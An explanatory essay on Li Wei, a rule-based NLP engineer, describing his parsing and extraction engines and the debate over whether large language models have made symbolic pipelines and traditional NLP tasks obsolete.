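# Li Wei on ChatGPT and the end of symbolic language processing

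## Li Wei's rule-based language engineering before ChatGPT

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that analyses and produces human language. End tasks, such as translation, summarization and question answering, produce results that users want, while intermediate tasks, such as finding the subject and verb of a sentence, only support later steps. For decades, engineers either wrote rules and dictionaries by hand or had programs derive patterns from data. Li Wei (李维), who signs his English papers Wei Li and blogs under the pen name 立委, built his career on hand-written rules. In posts from 2022 and 2023, he conceded that large language models, the technology behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, had overturned his field.

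In 2003 Li worked at Cymfony, a company in Williamsville, New York. That year, Srihari, Li and colleagues' *InfoXtract* described an engine for information extraction, which turns running text into database entries. US Air Force grants paid for part of the work, and Cymfony used the engine in its Brand Dashboard product. The 2008 journal version gives Li's address as Janya Inc., in nearby Amherst. The computer-science bibliography dblp also lists him under NetBase Solutions, without dates. By August 2012 he was leading the development of an engine that mined social media for consumers' opinions, and that year he explained to an audience how it worked in *Overview of Natural Language Processing (NLP)*.

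He was also working on Chinese. In a December 2011 exchange with a friend on 52nlp, a Chinese blog about the field, he wrote that Chinese processing occupied him "day and night", with a couple of European languages on the side. He said the friend's research had left little to do in word segmentation, the task of splitting Chinese text, which has no spaces, into words. He was willing to call this task finished more than a decade before he said the same of the field's other traditional tasks.

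### Rules, statistics and neural networks

Symbolic NLP uses rules and dictionaries that people write. A rule may state that a sentence consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and other rules then divide those phrases into smaller parts. A parser is a program that uses these rules and dictionaries to work out a sentence's grammatical structure, often as a tree. *Exploration 2.2*, an Oregon State University course page on the method, divides "I prefer a morning flight" into the subject "I" and a predicate, then divides the predicate into a verb and its object. Grammar alone cannot determine the meaning of another example on the page, "I saw a man with a telescope", which has two correct trees, one in which the speaker holds the telescope and one in which the man does.

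Statistical NLP replaces the rule writer's judgement with counts. An n-gram model records how often short runs of words occur and uses those frequencies to estimate which word is likely to come next. In *自然语言处理*, a Chinese translation of a lecture she gave at MIT in 2004, Barzilay (2009) gives the example of a program that must put "a", "the" or nothing in front of each noun. Writing down everything that guides an English speaker's choice would take a very long time. A statistical program instead learns the pattern from many samples of English.

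Neural NLP also learns from data, but it represents words as lists of numbers and passes them through layers of adjustable connections, so engineers no longer have to decide which features of the text to count. Before large-scale pre-training, the need for labelled data, meaning examples on which people have marked the right answer, seriously limited neural NLP. The review article *Progress in Neural NLP* found that neural methods did well where labelled data was plentiful but poorly where it was scarce.

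A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and usually trained further to follow instructions. The user gives it a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language. One such model can translate, answer questions, and write prose and code. *当 LLM 学会抽象，语言学还有什么不可替代的价值？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that such general models are gradually replacing the older practice of building a separate model for each task.

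### The parser and the extractor

Li's 2012 engine had two components, a parser and an extractor. The parser turned a sentence into a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. Li compared the result to the sentence diagrams of grammar school. The extractor searched the tree for patterns and used the matches to fill in a frame, a table whose columns stood for the facts a product needed.

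Li's example was "Apple launched iPhone 4s last month". The parser marks "Apple" as the logical subject (the actor), "launch" as the action, "iPhone 4s" as the logical object (the thing acted on) and "last month" as an adverbial. A rule in the extractor then matches that part of the parse tree and records a product launch. Product managers decided which columns a frame should have. Li's team checked whether the request was feasible and wrote rules and lexicons against a sample of real text. They also used some machine learning for classification and clustering.

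The parser worked in several passes, from shallow structure to deep, as a pipeline in which each module processes the output of the one before. Srihari and colleagues had described such a pipeline for the earlier engine at Cymfony. One module splits the text into words, and the next looks them up in a lexicon. Others tag each word as noun, verb and so on, detect names, and group words into simple phrases. Deep parsing then connects the phrases so that further modules can identify relationships and events.

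All the modules worked on a single shared data structure, and each could change it in only three ways, by adding or erasing a property of a word, grouping neighbouring words into a larger unit, or linking two units. Grouping makes the successive passes useful. Once a module has grouped "the very expensive new phone" into one unit, a later rule that looks for a subject next to a verb can ignore the four words before "phone". This keeps the rules short and the patterns fast to run, but a mistake in an early pass carries over into later ones.

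### A product review, step by step

The following review is an invented illustration, and its treatment is a simplified version of the passes in the two engines.

*I love the camera but hate the battery because it dies by noon.*

The program first splits the sentence into thirteen words and looks each one up. The lexicon marks "love" as a positive feeling, "hate" as a negative one, and "camera" and "battery" as parts of a phone. "Love" and "hate" can each be a noun or a verb, so the next pass tags both as verbs. Shallow parsing then groups words into the phrases "the camera", "the battery" and "by noon".

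Deep parsing adds the links. The verb "hate" has no subject beside it, but the person who hates the battery is plainly the person who loves the camera, and a deep parser makes that connection explicit:

```
love
├─ logical subject: I
├─ logical object: the camera
└─ but: hate
   ├─ logical subject: I
   ├─ logical object: the battery
   └─ reason: dies
      ├─ logical subject: it
      └─ time: by noon
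```

An extraction rule can now produce two rows by finding each verb of feeling, taking its logical subject as the opinion holder and its logical object as the target, and copying any attached reason.

| Who | About what | Verdict | Strength | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (the reviewer) | camera | positive | strong | (none given) |
| I (the reviewer) | battery | negative | strong | dies by noon |

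Working out that "it" refers to the battery is a separate problem. Li explained that the 2012 engine resolved such pronouns in a later phase, after retrieving the rows from storage and before showing them to the user. The same phase merged different wordings of one complaint, such as "cost-ineffective" and "expensive".

### The argument over depth

Li's main argument for this machinery was the information in the last column of the table. He said his competitors sorted comments into thumbs up and thumbs down, from which a company could learn how popular a brand was but not what to do about it. His engine could report details a company could act on, such as that people loved the iPhone 4s for its online speed and were annoyed that it did not support Flash.

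The statistical method he had in view is easy to write down. Kenneth Church, a leading figure in statistical NLP, gives the standard form in an essay to which this section will return, Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*. The program multiplies one ratio for every word in the review:

score(review) = ∏ Pr(word | positive review) / Pr(word | negative review)

A word raises the score if it is more common in positive reviews and lowers it if it is more common in negative ones. Li was right that this method ignores word order, since multiplication gives the same result in any order. Swapping "camera" and "battery" in the review above would leave the score unchanged, but the manufacturer would then send its engineers to the wrong part.

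Mainstream researchers replied with practical reasons. Church recounts that his generation chose broad, possibly superficial coverage over deep analysis of narrow domains because simple methods gave measurable results. Attempts to capture unusual links between distant words tended to fix a few rare cases and break more common ones.

Stronger evidence that deep parsing did not require hand-written rules came in May 2016, when Google released SyntaxNet, a neural parsing framework, with a trained English parser named Parsey McParseface. In *Announcing SyntaxNet*, Petrov (2016) billed it as the most accurate parser in the world. Lecture slides from UT Austin give its score as 94.61% on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of sentences with their parse trees. The score is the share of words attached to the correct parent, so a twenty-word sentence still contains about one wrong link on average.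 In *SyntaxNet in context*, Explosion, the company behind the NLP library spaCy, described the conceptual contribution as subtle and mostly a matter of careful experiment and tuning, and judged the parser "only inches ahead" of comparable research. Even so, Google's parser had learned from examples to produce the kind of tree that Li's team produced with rules.

It is hard to compare the accuracy of the two. Srihari and colleagues tested how well their engine found subject-verb-object relations. It got 196 right, got 13 wrong, reported 10 that did not exist and missed 31. Of the 219 relations it reported, 89.5% were correct (its precision), and of the 240 it should have found, it found 81.7% (its recall). Finding a whole relation is harder than finding a single link between two words, and 240 is a small sample. The results support Li's 2012 remark that the technology "just works" well enough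 to sell, but they don't show that rules work better than learning.

### Who supplies the knowledge

Statisticians also objected to rules because of the knowledge bottleneck. As Barzilay put it, a language program needs knowledge about language and about the world. In the symbolic approach, people must encode all of it in the computer, and there is always more to encode.

Li's engines partly addressed this problem by reducing the work of adding rules. At Cymfony, users could define their own events from rule templates that the software generated, so a customer interested in a new kind of event did not need thousands of labelled examples. Users could also load glossaries of the names that mattered in their business. Srihari and colleagues expected these to help most with organisations, where accuracy was in the high 80s, compared with more than 90% for people and places. Learning methods had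 their own bottleneck because somebody had to label the text, and neural systems performed poorly when data was scarce. The choice was largely between paying linguists and paying annotators, and which cost less depended on the job.

Li also had first-hand experience with machine learning. His publication list on dblp, under *Wei Li 0003*, includes papers on learning to classify names and distinguish word senses, alongside a 2003 paper on identifying English phrasal verbs with an expert lexicon. InfoXtract was a hybrid that used learned modules for names and co-reference (working out which expressions refer to the same thing), and its designers listed the balance between grammar and learning among their major objectives.

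Li's engine used rules to detect some sarcasm. In "Thank you for hurting my feelings", the contradiction between a positive phrase and a negative act marks the thanks as insincere. Asked about sarcasm in 2012, Li admitted that neither his system nor any other could detect most of it. But he said it was rare, and that in a large body of data the misses often made no statistical difference. The statisticians had used very similar reasoning to set aside long-distance links between words.

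### Church's pendulum

Some of the people who had led the statistical turn also came to doubt it. Church had helped start the revival of data-driven methods around 1988. In 1993 he and his allies set up a small workshop, and he recalls that they only wanted to be included. Funding was scarce at the time. The field had been failing at very hard problems, and easier ones, such as tagging parts of speech, promised steady results. By 2011 data-driven researchers had taken over the main conferences, and Church worried that "there is no longer much room for anything else". Students were no longer learning the objections that his generation had rebelled against.

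One of these came from the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who showed in 1969 that learning methods that add up weighted evidence cannot represent certain simple functions. In sentiment analysis, for example, "good" is positive and "bad" is negative, so "not" would need a negative weight to make "not good" negative and a positive weight to make "not bad" positive, but no number is both. A parser avoids this problem by attaching "not" to a particular word, so that a rule can reverse that word's value.

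The linguist Noam Chomsky's objection is more awkward for Li. Chomsky proved that a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed amount of memory, cannot handle unlimited centre-embedding, where a clause sits inside another clause with words on both sides of it, as in "The man who said that S, is arriving today", where S is any sentence. Church used this point to criticise popular statistical models. But Li described his own rule formalism as an extended form of cascaded finite-state processing, and a plain cascade with a fixed number of passes can handle only a fixed number of layers. Writing rules by hand therefore did not automatically avoid the limits theorists had found in statistical models, though this matters little in practice because, as Church concedes, real text seldom goes beyond two or three levels.

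Church did not recommend a return to rules either. He found it hard to name anything more effective than the approximations in use, and he mainly asked that the next generation learn their weaknesses. He also described the field's history as a pendulum that swings about every twenty years, and tentatively predicted a return to rationalism, the tradition of Chomsky and Minsky, in the 2010s. Instead, the field turned to neural networks. A network with several layers can represent the "not bad" pattern, which a weighted sum cannot, so neural networks overcame one of the old objections without a return to grammar.

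Some sceptics still took a much harder line. *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, argued that machine learning suits tasks such as search and summarising, which have no single correct answer, but fails at understanding, where the hearer must recover the one thought the speaker had in mind. Li's case in 2012 did not depend on so strong a claim, because he was selling a product that gave better answers than a count of thumbs up and thumbs down.

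### Pre-trained models before ChatGPT

Pre-training changed the dispute over knowledge, because a network that first learns from raw text needs far fewer labelled examples afterwards. DataFunTalk's *NLP Evolution*, a summary of an undated talk, gives an idea of how this looked to someone with a stake in symbolic parsing. The summary does not identify the speaker, so its views cannot be attributed to Li, although they are close to his engineering.

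The speaker described symbolic deep parsing and pre-trained neural models as two ways to reach the same goal. Both had many layers and took over much of the work once needed to handle a new domain. Pre-trained models reduced the need for labeled data, while deep parsers reduced the need for expert programmers, because once a parser had turned raw text into logical structure, software could generate the extraction rules to apply to it.

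The speaker proposed a semi-automatic procedure for financial documents. A user supplies a few seed examples, and the program derives a rule from each. The program then loosens the rules in controlled steps to accept related words or different contexts, while the user checks and corrects the results. DataFunTalk reports high precision for little manual effort but gives no figures. The speaker expected the rule-based and neural approaches to coexist for a long time, and did not think either would wholly replace the other. He also expected them to grow closer, for instance by converting the parser's graphs into the lists of numbers that neural networks use.

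## What Li Wei wrote about ChatGPT in 2022 and 2023

Searches found none of Li's 2022 and 2023 posts about ChatGPT, so the concession attributed to him above is unconfirmed. It is also unknown what he tried with the chatbot, which results surprised him, and how his readers replied. Some evidence of his views comes from correspondence in 2011 and a February 2025 post on language models.

Conceding that language models had overturned his field could have meant two things for Li, and an engineer can accept the first while rejecting the second. The first is that hand-written rules had lost in practice, because a trained network did the same jobs better or more cheaply. The second is that his theory of language was wrong, and that understanding a sentence does not depend on working out who did what to whom.

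In 2011 Li was confident about parsing. In emails that 52nlp published that December, a colleague identified only as G recommended Li's posts to M, a junior researcher who was about to work on word segmentation. G warned M that Li took a negative view of such research, and agreed with Li that the focus should now shift to parsing. M agreed only in part. He thought Li was offering a different perspective on disambiguation (choosing between possible readings), and remarked that beginners usually take the pipeline for granted.

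### Knowledge without a rule writer

By 2025 Li was describing a system that acquires knowledge without anyone writing rules. In *Does the New Reasoning Paradigm (Query+CoT+Answer) Support a New Scaling Law?*, written under his pen name, 立委 (2025), he joined a debate that his friend Zhang Junlin had started with an article on DeepSeek's R1. R1 is a Chinese reasoning model, meaning a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A scaling law describes how a model's performance improves as its developers use more data or computing.

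Li argued that a language model compresses its training text rather than storing it like a database, so it keeps the regularities but loses rare details. This would help explain why models invent facts, though Li did not discuss the problem in the post.

His example was "cat chases mouse". The sentence is a one-dimensional string of words, but it draws on several kinds of knowledge, including how the two species are related, how predators behave, how animals move, and which animal is the actor and which the patient (the one acted on). These kinds of knowledge combine into an enormous number of possible sentences. Twenty predators, twenty kinds of prey and ten verbs already give 4,000 sentences of the same shape. Li thought this explained why models kept improving as their training text grew from hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to trillions. Unless the new text is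 wholly redundant, more varied sentences help the model find the pattern behind them.

Actor and patient are close to the logical subject and logical object that Li's 2012 parser marked with hand-written rules. In 2025 he still counted these roles among the things a system must learn, but now the model learned them from text, along with the knowledge about cats and mice that people would have had to encode for a symbolic system. This is consistent with Li conceding that rules had lost in practice, and nothing in it suggests he had given up his view of what a sentence contains. However, it is weak evidence for either conclusion because it is a single example in an essay about something else.

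### Doubts about reasoning models

Li was much less impressed by the claim that reasoning models had opened a new route to steady improvement. His colleagues had been discussing progress as a series of S-curves, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. According to a summary that Li credited to a Professor Bai, models learn language first, because text is dense with linguistic knowledge. Common sense appears less densely in text, so learning it takes more computing power. Logical reasoning is rarer still, so it is more sensible to teach it using synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

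Zhang had observed that two scaling laws were gaining recognition alongside the one for pre-training. One covered reinforcement learning after pre-training, and the other test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it answers. Li thought these two probably formed a single curve. A user of R1 could switch its reasoning on, but could not improve the answer by giving the model more time. In his view, R1's chain of thought gave only an "illusion of slow thinking", because R1 had learned during training to write step by step but still produced one word after another in a single direction. He contrasted this with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which varies how far it searches while it plays.

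The argument goes too far if it means that the extra steps don't help. A model predicts each step from the text so far, including its earlier steps, so a long calculation can succeed where an immediate answer would fail, even if the habit of calculating was fixed in training. A scaling law requires only that performance rise predictably with the amount of computing, whether or not the user controls that amount.

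His point about response time is stronger. A developer pre-trains a model once, which barely affects how fast the finished model replies, but a chain of thought delays every answer. Li estimated that R1 might take several times as long as V3, the model it was built on, to solve the same problem, and he expected users to have limited patience. This is a practical reason for the curve to flatten, whatever longer reasoning might achieve in principle.

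Li anticipated that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic might reply that a week of computing would be well worth it for a problem such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He answered that the ability of language models to solve such problems was then "far from validated", and that extreme cases could not establish a general scaling law anyway. The second answer holds even if a model solves such a problem, because one success would not show how performance on ordinary tasks grows with computing.

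Li ended by doubting that the two curves alone would lead to artificial general intelligence, and thought the field might need "entirely new growth curves". He did not suggest that grammar or hand-written rules could provide them. His doubts in 2025 were about how much one method could improve language models, so they do not weaken or reverse a concession that such models had beaten rules.

They do not confirm one either, because 立委 mentioned neither parsing nor any earlier change of mind. He may have considered the subject settled, or thought it had no place in an essay on scaling. A dated blog post is good evidence of what its writer was willing to argue in public that day, but much weaker evidence of when he came to believe it. Leaving out a view also does not show that he had withdrawn it.

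## Were the traditional tasks and pipelines finished?

The view that the field's traditional tasks and pipelines were finished has been attributed to Li, but this is as unconfirmed as his concession, and the wording, date and reasons are unknown. Other people in the field reached the same conclusion or disputed it, and their evidence is relevant whether or not Li held that view.

"Finished" could mean that nobody needs intermediate tasks such as parsing, that one model can do every end task, or that rule-based systems have no commercial future. Any of these could be true without the others. A company might drop its parser and still train a separate model for each job, or use a language model for almost everything and keep a few hand-written rules for cases that require predictable output.

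### How a pipeline accumulates errors

The simplest argument against pipelines is arithmetic. Suppose a pipeline has five steps, each step gets 95% of sentences right, and a mistake at any step spoils the result. If the errors are independent and no later step repairs them, the share of sentences that come through intact is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Nearly a quarter of the sentences come out wrong, although each module looks good when its makers test it alone. Small differences in the modules matter a great deal:

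| Accuracy of each step | Accuracy after five steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% |

Real pipelines often do better than the usual figure of 77%, because their modules tend to fail on the same sentences. A long, badly punctuated sentence, for example, may cause errors in both the tagger and the parser. If five modules are each 95% accurate, the pipeline is 95% accurate when they all fail on the same sentences and 75% accurate when no two fail on the same one, so 77% is close to the worst case.

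Some mistakes are also harmless or fixable. If the program misread "by noon" in the camera review, the table would lose part of a reason but keep both opinions. In the Cymfony engine, a later module could remove a property that an earlier module had assigned to a word, so it could in principle correct a bad tag after more of the sentence had been analyzed. It is unknown whether Li ever answered the error argument this way, but the design of his engines would have allowed him to.

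With a language model, a user can paste in the camera review and ask for a table of who liked or disliked what, and why. The model predicts the table piece by piece from the instruction and the review, and no separate program tags the words or draws a tree. The model may well track something like grammar internally, but no engineer has to specify it. Little insight about language went into the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind these models. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University told Quanta Magazine, for its 2025 oral history of the field, that one of the transformer's inventors had made a point of this.

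The direct route still produces errors, but they no longer compound across modules. A model that gets 85% of the tables right outperforms the five-step pipeline above, even though each module in it is more accurate than the model.

The advantage disappears when developers chain models together. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India told Quanta that the first idea in India after ChatGPT came out was to let models work in English and put a translation system in front of them. In Bali's example, a literal Hindi translation of a maths problem about dividing a key lime pie would be correct but unhelpful, because most people in India have never heard of key lime pie.

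### Doing without a parser

A language model could be bad at parsing and still make parsers unnecessary. Someone who wants a contract translated doesn't care whether the translator can draw its sentences as trees. So a model's parsing score, high or low, doesn't show whether anyone needs a parser or wants the trees. The direct test would be to give the same language model the same end task with and without a parser's output and see whether the parser helped.

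Gao, Bai and Zhang (2023), in *System Report for CCL23-Eval Task 2*, came close to this test with a task that is usually an intermediate step. They further trained Baichuan-7B, a Chinese language model with seven billion adjustable connections, to turn sentences directly into meaning graphs, which show the concepts in a sentence and the relations between them. Their system performed about as well as existing methods without part-of-speech tags, dependency trees or complex rules, so the shallow steps had become optional even for a system designed for deep analysis.

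In the next year's contest, Chen, Pei and colleagues (2024) found in *System Report for CCL24-Eval Task 4* that Chinese language models could already produce some of these graphs from a few examples. After further training, the models beat the previous best system, and merging the graphs from several models improved the result again.

In another contest that year, Rang Li (2024), in *System Report for CCL24-Eval Task 2*, trained seven language models to produce a different kind of graph, one that shows in layers how the parts of a Chinese sentence relate. The entry came first and far outperformed models based on dependency trees. But its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.70 on the test set and 0.72 on a second, blind set, so the best entry still made many mistakes.

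Models given only a prompt did worse. Gao Junjie, Ma Boxiang and colleagues (2024), in *大语言模型的汉语框架语义分析能力评估*, tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model ChatGLM on frame analysis. A frame is a type of situation, such as buying, with roles such as buyer and goods. They compared these models with the best specialised system, which was built on BERT, a smaller pre-trained model released by Google in 2018. The language models came within 0.04 of its accuracy at naming the frame. Their F1 score was 0.13 lower at finding the words that filled the roles, and 0.39 lower at deciding which role each group of words filled.

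That last job is the closest of the three to what Li's parser did when it marked the logical subject and object, and it had by far the widest gap. Some of the gap may come from the labelling scheme, because the specialised system had trained on many sentences labelled that way, while the language models were given a few examples at most. They could have interpreted a sentence correctly and still chosen the wrong label. Language models did well in the contests once they had trained on labelled graphs, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the contests used other tasks.

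Another weakness was the form of the output. OwnYourAI reposted a study of constituency parsing, which divides a sentence into a tree of nested phrases. Parsers built from language models invented material, had trouble with very long phrases and produced invalid trees. The researchers suspected that the models' training text contained few such trees. These parsers also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text than chart-based parsers, which always return a valid tree because they score the possible phrases and build the best-scoring tree from them.

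The Chinese scores date from 2023 and 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then, so the gaps apply only to the models of that time. Newer comparisons would have to cover many tasks. *Large language models meet NLP* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still called the systematic study of these models across the field's tasks "largely unexplored".

The evidence is nonetheless fairly strong that builders of ordinary applications can leave out tagging and parsing, but this does not show that grammar is an illusion. The linguist Yuan Yulin (袁毓林, 2024) argued in *ChatGPT 等大型语言模型对语言学理论的挑战与警示*, an article on ChatGPT's challenge to linguistic theory, that the chatbot had overturned both the working methods of NLP and some firmly held beliefs in linguistics. Yuan introduced Chinese readers to a 2023 paper by Piantadosi, who concluded that machine learning had overturned and bypassed Chomsky's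 entire framework.

The word "bypassed" is much easier to defend than "overturned". A machine that writes good sentences without a hand-written grammar proves that engineers can skip the grammar, but it may not produce sentences the way people do. Yuan urged linguists to stop ignoring the models or dismissing them by appeal to authority or first principles, and to test their theories instead.

### One model for every end task

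Many researchers felt that their work had become obsolete almost overnight. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in 2020. He told Quanta that he tried it on the subjects of his recent doctoral students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that when ChatGPT arrived, many of the problems a large share of researchers were working on "just disappeared" in a day. A week later, at one of the field's main conferences, somebody asked whether this would be the last NLP conference.

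These researchers are more credible than a company praising its product, because the conclusion devalued their own expertise and they had every reason to resist it. But they were mostly describing which research still seemed worth doing. Christopher Potts of Stanford used to work a lot on sentiment classification, the task of labeling text as positive or negative, which Li's competitors sold as a service. He said such questions had become peripheral as the field turned to generating text. Researchers can lose interest in a question long before systems answer it reliably enough for a business.

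Others in the same oral history disagreed. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen did not think the field had solved its problem, and saw no reason for alarm. Emily Bender of the University of Washington called the move to using chatbots for everything "a dead end". In 2020 she and Alexander Koller had argued that a system trained only on the form of language can never learn its meaning. They compared it to a very intelligent octopus that learns to imitate human messages without knowing anything about life on land.

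Even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, their argument doesn't settle the practical question. A phone manufacturer that wants a table of complaints can check the table against the reviews without deciding whether the model understood them.

Information extraction is the end task that matters most for Li, because it was his product. De Longueville, who had worked in the field before the change, looked back on it in *Natural Language Processing vs Large Language Models*. He judged that language models could extract structured information from text "zero-shot", meaning from an instruction alone without worked examples, and that they outperformed earlier systems. A company can therefore get a first result without paying a linguist to write rules or an annotator to label data, the two costs that had divided the field.

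A first result may not be good enough to sell. The search engineer who blogs as softwaredoug (2025) wrote that jobs such as pulling colours and brands out of text and correcting spelling used to take months, but language models now quickly got him to "an 80% solution". He was pleased with that, and complained only that OpenAI had lost interest in such unglamorous work in favour of agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves.

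### Honnibal's case for separate modules

By 2023 some people were saying that language models had solved the whole of NLP. Willison (2023), in *Matthew Honnibal from spaCy on why LLMs have not solved NLP*, called this a common trope and pointed readers to a rebuttal by Honnibal, who created the spaCy library. Honnibal's fullest argument is in Explosion's *Against LLM maximalism*. The maximalist he describes asks the model to do the whole job in one go, arguing that each extra step adds more calls and more mistakes. The same objection had been made to traditional pipelines, and Honnibal thought it left out most of what makes software good.

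Honnibal's main example comes from Li's old business. A company wants to follow what people post about its brand, find mentions of its products and learn what the complaints have in common. Honnibal accepted that language models could transform this work, since they can summarise a batch of comments or name the themes, and the user can change the question at any time. He thought they might finally deliver the "insights" promised in earlier projects, which Li had also promised when he sold deep parsing.

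Suppose one prompt produces the summaries, and users also want to see the original mentions, each with a sentence of context. A second prompt may pick out a slightly different set of mentions, and then the company can't link a summary to the comments behind it. Asking for the mentions and their context in the first prompt makes the output longer, slower and more expensive to produce, and may make it less accurate.

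Li's 2012 engine did not have this problem because it extracted the facts once, stored them as rows and retrieved them when a user wanted an answer. A company can do the same with a language model by extracting the mentions once and building every view from the stored list, but the result is a pipeline with a language model as one of its modules.

Honnibal recommended something similar. He advised teams to build a quick prototype out of prompts, then pick a step with a definite right answer and spend two to five hours labelling examples to test it. The language model can suggest labels for people to correct, and the team then trains a small model on the corrected data. For classifying texts or finding names, he expected that a few hundred labelled examples would usually be enough for the small model to beat the large one. The finished product would use ordinary code and rules for whatever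 they could do exactly, and call the large model as rarely as possible.

He also wanted at least 1,000 labelled test examples to tell 91% accuracy from 90%, and he warned against celebrating a rise from 94 correct answers out of 103 to 96. Even 1,000 may be too few, because at 90% accuracy on that many random examples, chance alone typically moves the score by about one percentage point, which is the whole difference he wanted to detect. Testing both versions on the same examples helps.

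Honnibal's company makes spaCy, a tool for building such pipelines, so he had an interest in their continued use. His argument about linking summaries to comments holds despite that interest, because anyone can check it by running two prompts on the same data. His claim about small models is more likely to become outdated. The essay's sample code uses Davinci, a GPT-3 model, and a small model trained on a few hundred examples would have to perform much better to beat later models.

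Honnibal's pipeline also has quite different steps from Li's. He advised teams to choose steps whose correct answer makes sense whatever the application, such as whether a post mentions the company. An outsider can judge that, whereas judging a dependency tree takes training in grammar. Most of the work he described keeps the division into modules but drops the grammatical analysis. Klein (2023), in *Are LLMs the Beginning or End of NLP?*, saw the same conflict from a university. Machine learning rewards one large system trained end to end, but software engineers want separate parts they can understand and recombine.

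### Speed and cost

Honnibal's other objections were practical. Most programs cannot make a user wait several seconds for one prediction, and a company that sent every post on Reddit or Twitter to a language model would go broke. He expected the models to remain too slow for most systems for several years.

The objection that language models cost too much holds only while prices stay high. If the cost of running a model fell tenfold every year, for example, a brand-monitoring job that cost $100,000 would cost $10,000 after one year and $1,000 after two.

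The practitioner softwaredoug once preferred small open-source models that he could host himself, but he reconsidered when OpenAI and other large providers released their cheap "mini" and "nano" models. He still wanted speed and low cost, and saw no benefit for this work in models that reason at length before answering.

Cheaper language models don't help much when the alternative is almost free. In *When ChatGPT broke the field of NLP*, a forum discussion of the Quanta article, a commenter called teruakohatu, who works in academia, described using VADER to analyse a large collection of text. VADER scores sentiment with a dictionary of rated words and a handful of rules. The commenter called it flawed but vastly cheaper than a language model for getting a general idea, and thought many people paid for GPT only because it was the tool they knew. This is one anonymous person's experience. It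 is still a little awkward for Li, because VADER is a shallow symbolic program that gives roughly the thumbs up or down he had dismissed in 2012.

### The market for rules

Some developers believe hand-written rules have a much larger future than this. David de Hilster had worked in practical NLP for almost 40 years when he published *ChatGPT and the False Alarms of Singularity* (2023) on the website of VisualText, which promotes NLP++, a programming language for writing text analysers. According to an essay on the same site, nobody ever showed rule-based NLP to be wrong. Each laboratory invented its own notation, so linguists who mastered one could not use it at the next, and their knowledge was lost when the project ended. On this account, the field proved only that starting from scratch every time does not scale, and a stable, shared language would solve the problem.

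This partly explains the waste in the older work, but people still have to write the rules that a shared language preserves. The knowledge bottleneck that Barzilay described therefore affects NLP++ as much as any private notation, while a language model largely avoids it.

VisualText's *Why NLP++ Is the Only Technology That Can Ultimately Replace LLMs* bases its commercial case on control. An NLP++ program runs on the customer's own computer, gives the same output for the same input, and lets a programmer trace each result to a rule. Those are good reasons to use rules for a compliance check or a fixed document format, where an auditor may ask why the program flagged a sentence.

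The essay also promises "no hallucinations", which is true only in a narrow sense. A rule cannot make up a fluent paragraph, but it can match the wrong words and produce a fact that isn't in the text, as the Cymfony engine sometimes did. A faulty rule will also repeat its mistake on every similar sentence, although a programmer can find and fix the rule.

VisualText then calls NLP++ "the only viable alternative" to language models for this kind of work, but it ignores the small trained models that Honnibal recommends. Those models also run locally and give the same answer to the same input. They are harder to inspect than rules, but a team can build one from a few hundred examples without hiring a linguist. Rules keep a clear advantage where a customer needs an explanation for every result or can list all the cases in advance, but Li's engines were built to handle complaints from millions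 of people about their phones, in words that nobody can list.
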